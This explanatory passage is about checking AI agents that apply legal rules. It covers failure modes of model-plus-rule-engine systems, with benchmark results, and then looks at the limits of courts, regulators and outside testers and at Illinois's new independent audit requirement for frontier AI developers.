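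An evaluation is circular when its test cases or correct answers come from the model, prompt or developer under test. If the chain's developers used the agent's extracted rule to calculate the expected deadlines for 200 test cases, the agent could score 100 percent even if that rule misstated the statute.

A "decorative check" produces a result that nothing depends on. For example, a program might record that it couldn't find the quotation behind an extracted rule, but the rule is used anyway. The log would look to an auditor like evidence of care, even though the check had never kept a rule from being used.

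In a "silent rule override", ordinary code changes an answer before it reaches the rules. Handschuh and colleagues found this in a system built for a hackathon. When its judge model couldn't be reached, the code recorded "yes". When the judge returned "unclear", the code replaced that with yes or no by matching patterns in the text. The rules then used the altered answers, so their proofs omitted the step that had decided the case.

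They add a fifth failure, the "prose policy", in which the policy exists only as sentences in a prompt. Nobody can then test a change to the policy against known cases or tell which sentence produced a decision.

### When a rule engine helps

The measurements in *Hybrid AI Patterns* favour the combination of model and rules for long or repetitive tasks, but not for every task.

| Test | Model alone | Model with rules |
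|---|---|---|
| Intake interviews, up to 48 questions | At least 58 of 60 correct | 60 of 60 |
| Intake interviews, 64 questions | 39 of 60 | All correct |
| Intake interviews, 96 questions | 31 of 60 | All correct |
| Questions about 100 agreements | 0 of 6 complete lists correct | 10 of 10 questions correct |
| Telephone triage, first version | 274 of 280 | 243 of 280 |
| Telephone triage, after a correction | 274 of 280 | 278 of 280 |
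| Extraction with a small open model | 60% | 45% |

In the long interviews, with 64 and 96 questions, 45 of the model's 50 errors were unsafe. On a review of five easy documents, however, the model alone was right in all 12 runs, cost 0.28 cents instead of 0.72, and took a third of the time.

The small model did worse with rules because it often couldn't quote a passage exactly, so the quotation rule rejected correct values. A strict evidence requirement can therefore lower accuracy if the model can't supply evidence in the required form.

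In the triage test, all of the combined system's errors came from one problem in the model that judged callers' answers. The researchers found the problem in the recorded verdicts, and a model working alone leaves no comparable record. They fixed it in one place, and the corrected system then got 199 of 200 decisions right for new callers.

Handschuh and colleagues fixed their designs and success criteria before the runs, which makes the results more credible. But they also developed the rule engine, and most tests used artificial protocols and one family of models. In the artificial interviews, as in Simpson and colleagues' test of their own engine, the correct answers came from the same rules that the engine runs. The perfect scores show that the system skipped no steps and that the model understood the answers, but not that the rules had been extracted correctly from a law. Handschuh and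 colleagues also did not measure "Model Proposes, Rules Dispose" on its own.

### Courts and regulators

None of these checks can authoritatively settle what a disputed norm means. Law has procedures for that, and Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) lists them among law's advantages over morality as a standard for AI. The proceedings summarize discussions among more than forty scholars about AI agents that refuse to break the law, without claiming a consensus.

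Courts rule late and on few cases because someone usually has to suffer harm, learn about it and sue first. Hotel guests who never receive a letter may not know that anyone has their passport numbers, so a false clearance can prevent the lawsuit that would have exposed it. Meanwhile, an agent used by a thousand hotels can repeat the same misreading in all of them.

The threat of a lawsuit may not make companies or governments careful enough. Government officials often have legal immunity, and damages come out of public funds. Companies buy insurance, which encourages care only if insurers can price the risk accurately or help to reduce it. Sceptics at the workshop pointed to cybersecurity, where insurance doesn't seem to have improved security practices much. Regulators don't need to wait for a lawsuit, but Lawfare notes that monitoring opaque and widespread AI systems can be too costly or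 even unfeasible.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggested that agents could rely on predictions of court rulings. The proceedings treat these predictions as useful but incomplete, because people affected by a decision also need an explanation they can contest. The data are also weaker than the quantity of legal text suggests. Even briefs from the largest law firms frequently contain errors, and judges often deliberately leave parts of their reasoning out of their opinions. A model trained on those opinions may predict common cases well but have little evidence to draw on when no court has considered a question.

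Outside testers can examine a system before a dispute arises. The workshop's advice was to judge a legal test by whether its cases resemble real ones, how subjective the answers are, whether they will stay correct over time, whether they could leak into training data, and whether a developer could game the test. A test of the data-loss rule in which companies always notice losses on the same day would fail the first criterion, because both readings of the deadline would give the same verdict every time. Testers also need to specify whether they are testing a model, the whole system or a person using it. A good result in one jurisdiction may not hold in another.

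### Outside audits of AI developers

A few laws now require companies to hire outside auditors. Illinois requires independent audits of large AI developers, while California and New York do not (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Those two states only require developers to describe how they use third parties to assess risks (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*). The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the Illinois requirement as a shift from documenting safety procedures to demonstrating that they work, and compares the audits with those under the EU's Digital Services Act.

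The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 calculations. They must hire an auditor every year from January 2028. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work and reports whether the company has substantially complied. The company must publish the report and send it to the state, but may redact trade secrets and security details. DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version.

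The Illinois General Assembly defined an auditor's independence mainly in financial terms. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. These rules reduce the auditor's motive to be lenient, but they don't stop the auditor from using the developer's own model to analyse the documents, which could lead both to misread them in the same way. The act lists the subjects that the developer's safety framework must cover, but the developer writes the framework it must follow and so chooses much of the standard that the auditor applies.

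The audits also cover only catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so they wouldn't examine whether a hotel's agent counts a deadline correctly. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a draft federal bill would override state AI laws. If Congress passed it in that form, the Illinois requirement could disappear before the first audit.
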